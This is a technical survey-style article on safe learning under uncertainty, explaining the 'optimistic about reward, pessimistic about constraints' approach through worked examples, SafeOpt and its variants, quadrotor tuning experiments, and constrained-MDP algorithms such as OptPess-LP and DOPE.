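# Optimism About Goals, Pessimism About Safety Limits: How AI Systems and Their Developers Treat Uncertainty Asymmetrically

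## What it means to be optimistic or pessimistic about an unknown

In the study of decisions under uncertainty, optimism and pessimism are rules for choosing a single number to act on from a range of possible values. Optimism means using the most favourable value that the evidence allows, and pessimism means using the least favourable. A designer can program a system to use one rule for some quantities and the other for the rest.

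Many machine learning designs are optimistic about how much good an option will do and pessimistic about whether it breaks a safety limit. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026), a paper on choosing drug doses and similar quantities, describes its algorithm in these terms and calls the treatment "asymmetric". Companies that build large AI models have policies with a similar asymmetry. They go ahead with a new model in the hope of large benefits, but their own rules require them to withhold it until tests have ruled out certain dangers.

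### The terms

The *objective* is the quantity the decision-maker wants to maximize, such as reward, performance or benefit. A *safety limit*, or constraint, is a bound on cost or harm that the decision-maker must not cross, whatever the gain in the objective. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) distinguishes safety constraints from ordinary design requirements. A candidate that fails a design requirement has no practical use, but trying it does no serious damage. Trying a candidate that fails a safety constraint can break the equipment or kill someone, so the decision-maker has to check that a candidate is safe before trying it.

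The *confidence set* contains every value, or every model of the world, that is still compatible with the data at a stated error probability. For a single number, it is usually an interval with a lower and an upper bound. For example, if a reward always falls between 0 and 1, then after s independent trials its true average is below the observed average plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2s)), except with probability at most δ. At an error probability of 5%, that margin is 0.12 after 100 trials and 0.06 after 400.

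*Optimism* means acting as if the most favourable member of the confidence set were true, and *pessimism* means acting as if the least favourable member were. An optimist therefore uses the upper bound on reward but the lower bound on cost, and a pessimist does the reverse.

Write r⁺(x) and r⁻(x) for the upper and lower bounds on the reward of option x, c⁺(x) and c⁻(x) for the bounds on its cost, and τ for the limit. *The asymmetry*, optimism about the objective combined with pessimism about the safety limit, is then this rule:

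choose the x that maximises r⁺(x), among all x with c⁺(x) ≤ τ.

The options with c⁺(x) ≤ τ form the *certified set*: they satisfy the limit even on the pessimistic estimate. No value of r⁺(x), however high, gets an option into that set. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020) describes its own algorithm the same way, as a pessimistic assessment of which policies are available, followed by optimism within them. (A policy is a complete rule for acting, which fixes what to do in each situation.)

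### One example under five rules

Suppose the cost limit is 10 and there are three options.

| Option | Reward | Range of reward | Cost | Range of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 ± 1 | 4 to 6 | 6 ± 1 | 5 to 7 |
| B | 6 ± 3 | 3 to 9 | 8 ± 1.5 | 6.5 to 9.5 |
| C | 9 ± 3 | 6 to 12 | 9 ± 3 | 6 to 12 |

There are four ways to combine optimism and pessimism, and a fifth rule ignores the ranges and goes by the middle values.

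| View of reward | View of cost | Options within the limit | Their reward scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Optimistic | A, B, C | 6, 9, 12 | C |
| Pessimistic | Optimistic | A, B, C | 4, 3, 6 | C |
| Pessimistic | Pessimistic | A, B | 4, 3 | A |
| Optimistic | Pessimistic | A, B | 6, 9 | B |
| Average | Average | A, B, C | 5, 6, 9 | C |

Every rule that allows C selects it, though its true cost may be 12. Using averages doesn't prevent this, because the average cost of 9 doesn't show how high the cost could be. Researchers also deliberately use optimism about both reward and cost as a method. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds its exploration policy from an upper bound on reward and a lower bound on cost.

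The rules also differ in what happens after the first choice. A learner who follows the asymmetry tries B and observes its reward. If B's true reward is only 4, B's upper bound soon drops below A's and the learner switches to A, having lost at most 2 per trial in the meantime. A learner who is pessimistic about both rewards and safety limits never tries B, so B's lower bound stays at 3. Because A's reward cannot be lower than 4, this learner stays with A permanently, even if B's reward is 9.

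Pessimism about the limit has the same defect, and the asymmetric approach keeps it. The learner never tries C, so its upper bound on C's cost stays at 12 unless the trials of A and B carry some information about C. If the middle values are correct, C is within the limit, and a learner that settles on B gives up 3 units of reward every round. That loss counts as *regret*, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy that respects the limit.

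If the decision-maker already knows A is safe, A can serve as the *fallback policy*, the one used when nothing better is certified. The difference between the limit and the fallback's cost is the *slack*, here 10 − 6 = 4, which exploration uses up. If the limit is lowered to 9, only A remains certified, so optimism about reward cannot affect the choice. If the limit is lowered to 6, even A fails, because its cost may be 7. This is *paralysis*, the state in which pessimism rules out every useful option, or every option.

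### Where the two halves come from

Optimism about reward comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts and must repeatedly decide which one to play. Sticking with the machine that has paid best so far may mean never discovering a better one. William Thompson raised the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind. In 1985 Lai and Robbins introduced the upper confidence bound, proved a lower bound on regret (the expected payout lost by not always playing the best machine), and gave a rule that reaches this bound in the long run (Ren and Zhang, 2024, *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe the general method as collecting the environments that are consistent with the data, finding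 the most favourable one, and doing whatever would be best there. With slot machines, this means adding a margin for uncertainty to each machine's observed average payout and playing the machine with the highest total.

A machine can score high because it has paid well or because it has rarely been played. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a short argument that covers both cases. If the margins are valid, the chosen machine's score is at least the best machine's score, which is at least the best machine's true average. The chosen machine's true average is at most two margins below its own score. A wrong play therefore loses at most two margins, and every play shrinks the margin of the machine played. This problem has no safety limit, and the total loss against the best machine grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays.

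Pessimism about limits has roots in operations research. In *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) worked on scheduling heating oil for Standard Oil of New Jersey, whose sales depended on the weather. They first modelled the problem as a game against nature, with the weather as the opponent. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) later explained in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that the "clairvoyant malevolence" of such an opponent did not match how weather behaves. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but the weather had already made that impossible on several occasions and could do so again. They therefore rewrote the policy as a chance constraint, which requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability, such as 99%.

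Robust optimisation requires a constraint to hold for every value of the uncertain data in a given set, without assigning probabilities to those values. The idea goes back to Soyster's *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (1973), but researchers ignored it until about 1997, according to Nemirovski's *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* (2012). Nemirovski motivates the method with results from 90 standard test problems in linear programming. In 13 of them, random errors of 0.01% in the data were enough to make the ordinary solution violate some constraint by more than 50%. Optimal solutions tend to lie at the limits of the constraints, where a small error can cause a large violation.

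The designer chooses the size of the set. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) gives the rough rule that a bigger set means a safer solution and a worse objective value. It also reports that planning for the worst case over a well-chosen set can satisfy a chance constraint, which requires a limit to hold with at least a given probability. For example, if the uncertain coefficients of a linear constraint vary independently and symmetrically within known bounds, a solution that satisfies the constraint everywhere in an ellipsoid of radius Ω will satisfy it with probability at least 1 − e^(−Ω²/2), which is 98.9% at Ω = 3.

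Robust optimisation usually treats the objective and the constraints alike. It judges both by their worst case, so the planner maximises the gain that the uncertainty set guarantees. In the example above, such a planner picks A. The asymmetric approach is pessimistic about the limit, as in robust optimisation, and optimistic about the objective, as in bandit algorithms. Researchers had already used this combination in bandit problems with a safety limit when Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, extended it to multi-step tasks and called it "optimistic pessimism in the face of uncertainty". The usual defence is that the next trial can correct a disappointing reward but may not be able to undo a broken limit.

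### Which uncertainty, and which limit

The "±" in the example could mean two things. B may have one fixed average cost that nobody has measured well, in which case more data will narrow the range of 8 ± 1.5. Or the average may be known to be 8, with the cost of individual uses varying around it, and more data won't reduce that variation. If the variation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, about one use in eleven will cost more than 10.

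Dragazis and Pacchiano keep the two apart. In their model a learner sees a patient's measurements, picks a dose a between 0 and 1, and then observes a benefit and a toxicity. A dose is certified if

g(a) × (highest plausible average toxicity + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ,

where g is a known dose-response curve, κ bounds the scatter and δ is the share of unsafe outcomes that the designer will tolerate. As data accumulate, the highest plausible average comes down towards the truth. The allowance for scatter stays where it is. Since g multiplies both, a larger dose raises the average toxicity and also makes the result less predictable.

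The allowance makes a large difference in practice. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's experiments, an algorithm that limited only the expected cost exceeded the threshold in 13% to 24% of rounds, depending on the threshold, while their own algorithm did so in 0.02%. They concede that the comparison is not entirely appropriate, because the other method was not designed to control individual outcomes. The concession is fair, but it is also a good reason to check whether a guarantee covers individual outcomes or only the expected cost.

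A limit also needs a time span. If costs alternate between 4 and 14, their average of 9 is within a limit of 10, but every second step exceeds it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety limit. Some cap the expected total over a run, some cap the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and the strictest require the cost to stay under the threshold at every step with probability 1.

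Some of these limits imply others. The probability of ever being unsafe cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so capping the expected number at 0.01 also caps the probability at 1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on walking and flying robots, uses a limit on total cost in this way to secure a limit on probability, and notes that the two are not equivalent. For example, a robot that is safe in 99 runs out of 100 and spends 50 steps in the danger zone in the other run has a 1% probability of ever being unsafe, which meets the probability limit. Its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, fifty times the cap, so it fails the total-cost limit.

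### Proxies, tests and gates

The cost in each of these cases is measurable, but it is often only a *proxy*, a learned or measured stand-in for what people really want or fear. Dragazis and Pacchiano also ran their algorithm on NASA records of ageing lithium-ion batteries, treating the current as the dose, the change in voltage as the reward and the temperature as the cost. If temperature is a proxy for battery damage, a charging pattern that wore out the cells while the sensor stayed cool would be a *loophole*, a way to pass the pessimistic test while causing the harm the test is meant to prevent.

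Nobody can put a credible "±" on the harm that a new AI model might do, so AI companies use *rule-out evaluations* instead of an upper bound on that harm. These tests aim to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and safeguards apply if they fail to show this. A *release gate* is a rule that blocks training, internal use or deployment until stated safety conditions hold. Together, the evaluations and gates roughly replace the condition c⁺(x) ≤ τ, but they rely on human judgement where the algorithms use a formula.

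### Three questions for every case

Before any data arrive, the upper bound on cost is high for nearly every option, so the set certified as safe may be empty and the first safe option has to come from prior knowledge. Liu and colleagues assume, for their zero-violation algorithm, that the learner already knows a policy with some slack. Dragazis and Pacchiano can start from a dose of zero, which has no toxicity, but the learner gains no information from a round at that dose. In other settings, an engineer or a manager has to vouch for the starting point.

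The bandit argument for optimism works because the gambler sees the payout after every coin and can correct an estimate that is too high. When the reward arrives late, or only through a proxy, r⁺ can stay too high for a long time.

The guarantees hold only while the true values lie inside the confidence set. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's analysis, they do so with probability at least 1 − 3δ′, where δ′ is the error probability allowed in estimation, provided the assumed bounds on the noise and the unknown parameters are correct. If B's true cost were 11, outside its range of 6.5 to 9.5, an algorithm with this asymmetry would still certify B as safe and choose it every round until somebody measured the cost and corrected the range.

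## SafeOpt: tuning a machine without crossing a limit

Engineers often tune a machine by trying settings on the machine itself, where a bad setting can do damage. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the SafeOpt algorithm for such problems. The paper applied it to film recommendations and to electrical stimulation of the injured spinal cord, where a bad pattern can be painful.

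The original version of SafeOpt uses one unknown function f for both the objective and the safety limit. The performance f(x) of a setting x should be as high as possible and must never fall below a threshold h. Because this limit is a minimum, pessimism here means using the lower bound on f(x).

### One round of the algorithm

SafeOpt needs a finite list of settings and at least one "seed", a setting already known to be safe. It models performance as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before any trials, the designer chooses a kernel, a formula that determines how strongly the performance of two settings is correlated at a given distance. After a few trials, the model gives every setting a predicted performance μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near settings already tried and large far from them.

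Each round has five steps.

1. For every setting, compute a lower bound l(x) = μ(x) − √β·σ(x) and an upper bound u(x) = μ(x) + √β·σ(x), where β controls the width. If an earlier round gave a tighter bound, keep that one.
2. Certify every setting x′ for which some certified setting x satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. Here d is the distance between the two settings, and L is the Lipschitz constant, a cap on how much performance can change per unit of distance.
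3. Among the certified settings, find the potential maximisers. These are the settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound.
4. Find the potential expanders, the certified settings that would enlarge the certified set if their performance turned out to equal their upper bound.
5. From these two groups, try the setting with the widest interval, then update the model.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and a certified setting has a lower bound of 1.0. If L is 2, performance can drop by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it stays at or above the threshold for a distance of (1.0 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4. SafeOpt certifies every setting within that radius without trying them. If the original setting's upper bound is 1.4, a good result there could extend the radius to as much as 0.6, which makes the setting a potential expander.

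Now suppose the true constant is 4. Only a radius of 0.2 is justified, and performance at a distance of 0.4 could be as low as 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6. Repeating the trial at the centre makes this worse, because it tends to raise the lower bound, which further enlarges the radius calculated with the wrong L.

SafeOpt is optimistic in steps 3 and 4, where it uses upper bounds to decide which trials are worthwhile. Step 4 is even optimistic about safety. But both steps choose only among settings that have passed step 2, which uses the lower bound.

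### What the guarantee covers

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries a setting below the threshold. With the same probability, after enough trials it also identifies a setting within ε of the best one it could safely reach. The number of trials the proof requires grows with the number of reachable settings and with 1/ε².

The proof has several conditions. The seed must really be safe, the measurement noise must be bounded, and L must be a valid cap. The designer must also know a bound B on the function's norm in the "reproducing kernel Hilbert space", a number that measures how large and irregular the function is by the standards of the chosen kernel. B enters the formula for the width of the intervals:

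β = 2B + 300·γ·ln³(t/δ),

where t is the number of the trial and γ is the most that t trials could reveal about the function. This is extremely cautious. Even with γ = 1 and an error probability of 1%, the margin at the tenth trial is more than 300 standard deviations.

The guarantee covers only settings that SafeOpt "could safely reach", which may exclude the best one. For example, performance might form two hills, one of height 1.5 where the seed lies and another of height 3, separated by a dip to 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2. As SafeOpt approaches the dip, the lower bounds fall towards 0.2 and the certified radius shrinks to zero. It can't jump across either, because with a valid L the radius around a certified setting never includes an unsafe one. SafeOpt therefore settles on the lower hill, and the guarantee still holds.

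Sui and colleagues show that this limit applies to any algorithm with the same information. An algorithm that can learn performance only to within ε cannot establish that a setting outside the reachable set is safe. A second seed on the higher hill would solve the problem, but somebody would have to know in advance that this setting was safe.

The spacing of the settings can create a similar barrier. If L is 2 and neighbouring settings are 0.1 apart, a setting needs a lower bound of at least 0.4 before SafeOpt can use it to certify its neighbour as safe. A narrow ridge with a performance of 0.3 is safe along its whole length, but SafeOpt may never be able to cross it.

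### Why optimism about reward can stop expansion

The simplest form of the asymmetry is to choose the point in the certified set with the highest upper bound on reward. Sui and colleagues tested this rule, which they called Safe-UCB, on 100 random functions over a 50 × 50 grid, running it from 100 different seeds per function for 100 trials each. On average, it ended up further from the best reachable value than SafeOpt did.

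Safe-UCB can miss better settings because it ignores mediocre ones at the edge of the certified set. Suppose a setting in the middle has a performance between 2.0 and 2.2, and one at the edge has a performance between 0.5 and 1.5. Safe-UCB never tries the edge setting, because 1.5 is less than 2.0. But a result of 1.4 there would certify more settings as safe, and one of them might have a performance of 3. SafeOpt tries the edge setting because it has the wider interval and is a potential expander.

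On real data, however, the two algorithms performed similarly. Sui and colleagues used film ratings from 943 people and muscle responses from rats with spinal injuries. Both algorithms rarely made an unsafe choice, whereas a version with no safety limit soon did. For one user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, the unrestricted version's fourth recommendation was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold.

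*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) separates the two jobs completely. Its algorithm, StageOpt, first tries only potential expanders. Once the certified set stops growing, it chooses the setting with the highest upper bound on reward. This makes the optimistic rule much less likely to cut expansion short.

The separation also helps when safety and benefit are different quantities. In a clinical trial, for example, doctors could ask the patient only about comfort in the first stage. When few tests are possible, however, the first stage may use many of them to map safe settings that have little benefit.

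In simulations of 30 combinations of functions, with 10 seeds each, StageOpt expanded the certified set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. The researchers then used StageOpt to choose stimulation patterns for a patient with tetraplegia, in 564 gripping trials over 10 weeks. StageOpt tried no unsafe patterns, and after about 400 trials its choices clearly beat the physicians' best one. But the trials involved only one patient, and the method assumes that the patient's response to stimulation doesn't change over time. Ten weeks of practice could account for some of the improvement.

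SafeOpt and StageOpt both judge a potential expander by the width of its interval. Bottero, Luis and colleagues argue in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that width is only a proxy for what a trial would reveal about safety. If measurements at one setting are very noisy, its interval can stay wide even though another trial there would reveal little.

Their method calculates how much information a trial at a certified setting x would give about whether an uncertified setting z is safe, and looks for the pair with the highest value. A second calculation measures how much a trial would reveal about the best achievable reward. A trial can therefore be worthwhile for what it reveals about safety, even if the setting tried cannot be the best. The method needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a grid of settings, but its intervals still depend on the bound B.

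### The quadrotor experiments

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) reported the first use of SafeOpt on a real robot, a small commercial drone with four rotors. They tuned two numbers in its position controller, one for the response to position and one for the response to velocity. There were 10,000 candidate combinations, including some certain to cause a crash.

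In each trial the drone had to move one metre, and the researchers scored the first five seconds. The starting controller was stable but performed poorly. The safety limit was a minimum score, meant to exclude controllers significantly worse than the starting one. The researchers point out that the limit can't equal the starting controller's score, because SafeOpt would then have no margin for certifying nearby controllers as safe.

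After 30 trials, the algorithm had found a controller with a fast, smooth response, and no trial had broken the limit. An ordinary optimiser would have begun with the combination it knew least about, which was unstable. The result is encouraging, but 30 trials are too few to show that failures are rare. A method with an independent 5% chance of failure on each trial would still complete 30 trials without a failure about one time in five.

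*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended SafeOpt to several safety limits that are separate from the objective. One of its experiments shows why this was necessary. The researchers scored a more sophisticated drone controller only on how closely the drone followed the target position. When the only safety limit was a minimum on that score, the algorithm moved towards increasingly aggressive controllers. These amplified measurement noise, and the researchers stopped the experiment after a serious crash.

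The score was a bad proxy for safety, since an aggressive controller can follow the target closely and still be close to losing control. The researchers added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the drone could rotate. With this limit, the algorithm stopped expanding its search before it reached the dangerous controllers. In another experiment, the drone flew in a circle, first at 1 metre per second. Using what the algorithm had learned at lower speeds, the researchers raised the speed in steps to 1.8 metres per second without breaking the limits on rotation and tracking error.

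### When the constants are guesses

In the drone experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues set the margin at two standard deviations instead of using the intervals from the proof. They also left out the Lipschitz constant and certified any setting whose own lower bound was above the threshold. They acknowledge that a constant margin roughly limits the probability of failure in each trial, not over the whole run.

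In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) wrote that, as far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the proven margin with a rule of thumb, usually two, three or four standard deviations, so the safety guarantee doesn't apply to those implementations.

To test whether this matters in practice, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 artificial functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran several versions of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function. Some versions used a newer, much tighter formula for the margin, which is valid if the bound on the norm is correct.

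| Version | Never started exploring | Broke the limit | Broke the limit, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, margin of 2 standard deviations | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound of 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound of 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound of 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
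| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The first three numeric columns are shares of runs. Final performance is the gain over the threshold, as a share of the largest possible gain.

The 28.62% is for the worst of the 100 functions, and the average for that version is about 4%. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and an engineer tuning one machine is dealing with only one function. With a norm bound of 2.5, the average failure rate was below the 1% that the researchers allowed, but on one function more than 13% of runs were unsafe.

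The table also shows why people guess the bound. With the correct bound, SafeOpt is safe but never gets started in 30% of runs. With a bound twice as high as necessary, it never gets started in two runs out of three. A cautious engineer who doesn't know the norm and sets a high bound can easily end up with an algorithm that does nothing.

There is also no good way to find out the norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of it and found none that would turn ordinary engineering knowledge into a usable upper bound. Engineers can't use trial runs to tune the margin either, because those runs would already have to be safe. A wrong kernel can also cause errors. Even with the correct norm, SafeOpt crossed the limit in some runs when the researchers gave it a kernel in which performance varied over distances four times longer than it really did.

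Their solution is the last version in the table, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization). It certifies a setting x′ after a measurement y at x if

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. If y is 1.1 and E is 0.1, the lower bound is 1.0, and with L = 2 and a threshold of 0.2 the certified radius is again 0.4. As long as E and L are valid, the result is certain, with no error probability at all. The Gaussian process only helps to decide which certified setting to try next, so a bad model can waste trials but can't make the algorithm certify an unsafe setting. The designer is free to be as optimistic as they like about where to look.

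LoSBO's good results depend on a valid Lipschitz constant, L. In the experiments, the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do with a real machine. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Berkenkamp and colleagues had dropped L because they found it harder to specify than a kernel, and Bottero and colleagues also call it difficult to tune.

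Fiedler and colleagues have the better argument about safety, since an engineer can at least understand and check a claim about how quickly performance changes. But a controller close to instability can get worse abruptly, and a valid L for such a machine may be so large that LoSBO can hardly expand the set of settings it treats as safe.

LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's proof that exploration will eventually cover the reachable set. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it can fail to explore properly, although they did not see this in their experiments. For problems with more than about three parameters, where a grid becomes impractical, they propose a variant that chooses the point with the highest upper bound on reward within LoSBO's certified set. This is the Safe-UCB rule with a different safety test, so it could get stuck in the same way. They accept that risk and report excellent performance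 on artificial and benchmark functions. By 2025 they were working on a controller for cars and on versions with several safety limits.

Conformal calibration is another way to avoid guessing a smoothness constant. It widens the margin after a violation and narrows it after safe trials, so that the long-run share of violations stays close to a chosen rate. The system must therefore be able to tolerate some violations. That may be acceptable for film recommendations, where a violation does little harm, but much less so for a drone that could crash on the first one.

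## OptPess-LP: learning under a cost budget with no violations

SafeOpt tries one setting per trial, and each trial starts afresh. In many tasks, however, each decision affects the next, and the safety limit applies to the total cost of the sequence. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a base station that streams media to a device. In each of ten time slots, the station chooses either a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, which does so with probability 0.1. The device stores up to 20 packets in a buffer and plays them at random intervals. The station should keep the buffer from emptying, but it may use the fast service only five times per ten slots on average.

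### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. Each action also earns a reward that depends on the state. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost for each action and a limit τ on the total. The problem is then:

maximise the expected total reward, subject to: expected total cost ≤ τ.

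The learner repeats this problem for K episodes of H steps each. It is given the states, actions and limit in advance, but not the rewards, costs or transition probabilities. Before each episode, it picks a policy based on data from earlier episodes.

The limit applies to expected cost, so "zero violations" here means that every policy the learner runs has an expected cost within the limit. A station that tosses a coin to decide whether to use the fast service in all ten slots or in none meets the limit, although half of its episodes cost 10. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) uses a stricter limit that applies in every state, and its algorithm works in two stages, like StageOpt.

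### One episode of the algorithm

OptPess-LP, by Liu and colleagues, starts with a fallback policy whose expected cost c₀ is known and below the limit τ. The slack is τ − c₀. S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and δ is the error probability. Each episode has six steps.

1. For every state, action and time step, count the earlier visits N. From these visits, estimate the reward, the cost and the probability of each next state.
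2. Compute a margin β = √(Z/N), where Z = ln(16·S²·A·H·K/δ). If N is zero, use 1 instead.
3. Add (1 + H·S)·β to each cost estimate.
4. Add (1 + H·S + 4H(1 + H·S)/(τ − c₀))·β to each reward estimate.
5. Calculate the fallback policy's total cost from the raised estimates. If it is at or above the midpoint between c₀ and τ, run the fallback policy.
6. Otherwise, take all policies whose raised total cost is at most τ, and run the one with the highest raised total reward.

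Step 6 is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Its variables are the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action at each time step. Total reward and total cost are weighted sums of these probabilities.

In the step 3 multiplier, the 1 allows for error in the cost estimate and the H·S allows for error in the transition probabilities. Each of the S probabilities may be off by β, and ending up in a different state can change the remaining cost by as much as H. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the true values lie within their margins. In that case no policy's true cost is higher than its raised cost, so every policy that passes step 6 is safe.

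At first even the fallback policy fails the test, so the learner runs it based on prior knowledge that it is safe. Once the fallback's raised cost drops below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget, at least half of that gap is free, and policies that differ slightly from the fallback also pass.

Earlier algorithms, such as OptCMDP (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020), were optimistic about both reward and cost. OptCMDP's bounds on regret and total violation both grow with √K, where K is the number of episodes, so 100 times as many episodes makes each bound ten times as high. OptPess-LP is optimistic about reward but pessimistic about cost. Its regret bound also grows with √K, but with probability at least 1 − δ it has no violations.

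### Why the optimism has to be so large

The bonuses in steps 3 and 4 are linked because the reward multiplier is calculated from the cost multiplier. Suppose an episode has 10 steps, there are 5 states, and the slack is 1. The cost multiplier is 1 + 10 × 5 = 51. The reward multiplier is 51 + 4 × 10 × 51 = 2,091, which is 41 times as large.

With 2 actions, a billion episodes and an error probability of 5%, the margin for an untried action is 5.7. Its raised cost is about 292 and its raised reward about 12,000, although no episode's true cost or reward can exceed 10. With half the slack free, the learner can take this action about once in 580 episodes and stay within its budget. That adds about 20 to the policy's raised reward, twice the most any policy could truly earn, so the linear program uses the free slack for exploration. If both multipliers were 51, the action would add only 0.5,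 and the learner might stay with a familiar, mediocre policy.

Liu and colleagues' proof shows where the division by slack comes from. The best safe policy may fail the pessimistic test because its raised cost exceeds its true cost by some amount e. But the learner could toss a weighted coin at the start of each episode and run the best policy with probability γ and the fallback policy otherwise. This mixture passes the test if

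γ = slack / (slack + 2e).

The best policy is guaranteed a smaller share when there is less slack. With e = 2, its share is at least 1/2 when the slack is 4, and at least 1/5 when the slack is 1.

The proof requires the raised reward of this diluted mixture to be at least the best policy's true reward. The best policy's raised reward must therefore exceed its true reward by 2e/slack times that true reward. The true reward can be as high as H, and e can be as high as 2(1 + H·S) times the sum of the margins along the way. With these maximum values, the excess is the sum of the margins multiplied by 4H(1 + H·S)/slack, the last term in step 4.

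The same term appears in the regret. An episode's loss is at most the difference between its policy's raised reward and true reward. The margins shrink with the square root of the number of visits, so these losses add up to a total proportional to √K/slack. Halving the slack doubles this part of the bound.

The initial phase with the fallback policy is even more sensitive, because the bound on its length grows with 1/slack² when the slack is below 1. It can be extremely long. In the example, even if the fallback policy always visits the same state at each step and the estimated averages are exactly right, step 5 requires

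10 × 51 × √(32.7/N) < 0.5,

which takes about 34 million episodes. The algorithm is perfectly safe during that time, but it's no better than the policy it started with.

If nobody knows the fallback policy's cost, estimating it takes comparatively few episodes. Liu and colleagues suggest running the policy until an upper estimate of its cost is reliably below the limit. In the example, this takes about 40 episodes and uses at most half the slack.

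### OptPess-PrimalDual: a bounded total violation

Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, doesn't need a fallback policy. The designer only has to know that some policy with cost c₀ exists. The algorithm puts a penalty on cost and adjusts the size of the penalty after each episode.

1. Tighten the limit from τ to τ − ε, where ε shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of episodes so far.
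2. Estimate both reward and cost optimistically.
3. Run the policy with the highest estimated reward minus the price times the estimated cost.
4. Raise the price if the estimated cost was above the tightened limit, and lower it otherwise, though never below zero.

The only pessimism here is in ε, which tightens the limit. Because the cost estimates are optimistic, untried actions appear to have low costs and the learner tries them, including some that break the limit. As the learner gathers data, the estimates improve and the tightening outweighs their remaining optimism. The total tightening grows with √K, fast enough to cancel the accumulated estimation errors, so the total violation stays below a constant however long the learner runs. The algorithm is also faster to compute, because step 3 needs only dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step of the episode.

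The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the constant can be very large. In the example with 10 steps, 5 states and a slack of 1, ε takes about 9 billion episodes to fall to half the slack, and the bound on the total violation grows in proportion to that number. Actual violations may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

The total is also a net figure, so an episode that is 2 under the limit cancels one that is 2 over. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can swing between violations and overcautious episodes and still score zero. This may be acceptable for an energy budget, but it makes no sense for injuries, since a safe day doesn't undo the previous day's accident.

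### Double optimism

Liu and colleagues did not test OptPess-LP in experiments. When Bura and colleagues implemented it, they found its performance "singularly bad" and saw that it kept choosing the fallback policy for long stretches. They attribute this to its pessimism about cost, which they say discourages exploration too strongly, even with the large reward bonus.

Their own algorithm, DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration), adds a second kind of optimism, about where actions lead. OptPess-LP evaluates every policy with the estimated transition probabilities. DOPE chooses a policy and a set of transition probabilities together, using the most favorable probabilities that are compatible with the data.

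This could make an unsafe policy look safe, so DOPE adds a penalty to its cost estimates. The penalty is at least as large as the error in total cost that wrong transition probabilities can cause. Any policy that passes the test with the favourable probabilities therefore also passes with the true ones.

Bura and colleagues compared the algorithms on the streaming task and on a small task with three states arranged in a circle, averaging over 20 runs. OptCMDP learned fastest on the streaming task but broke the limit by a wide margin. DOPE and OptPess-LP never broke it. After an initial phase with the fallback policy, DOPE's regret slowed towards √K growth, while OptPess-LP's regret was still growing at a constant rate.

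These tests were fairly easy for DOPE, because the fallback policy used only a fifth of the budget, which left a slack of 4 out of 5 in the streaming task. Bura and colleagues also found somewhat lower regret with less cautious fallback policies. The bound suggests the opposite, since a less cautious policy leaves less slack. But such a policy probably also earns more reward while the learner is using it, which the worst-case bound doesn't account for.

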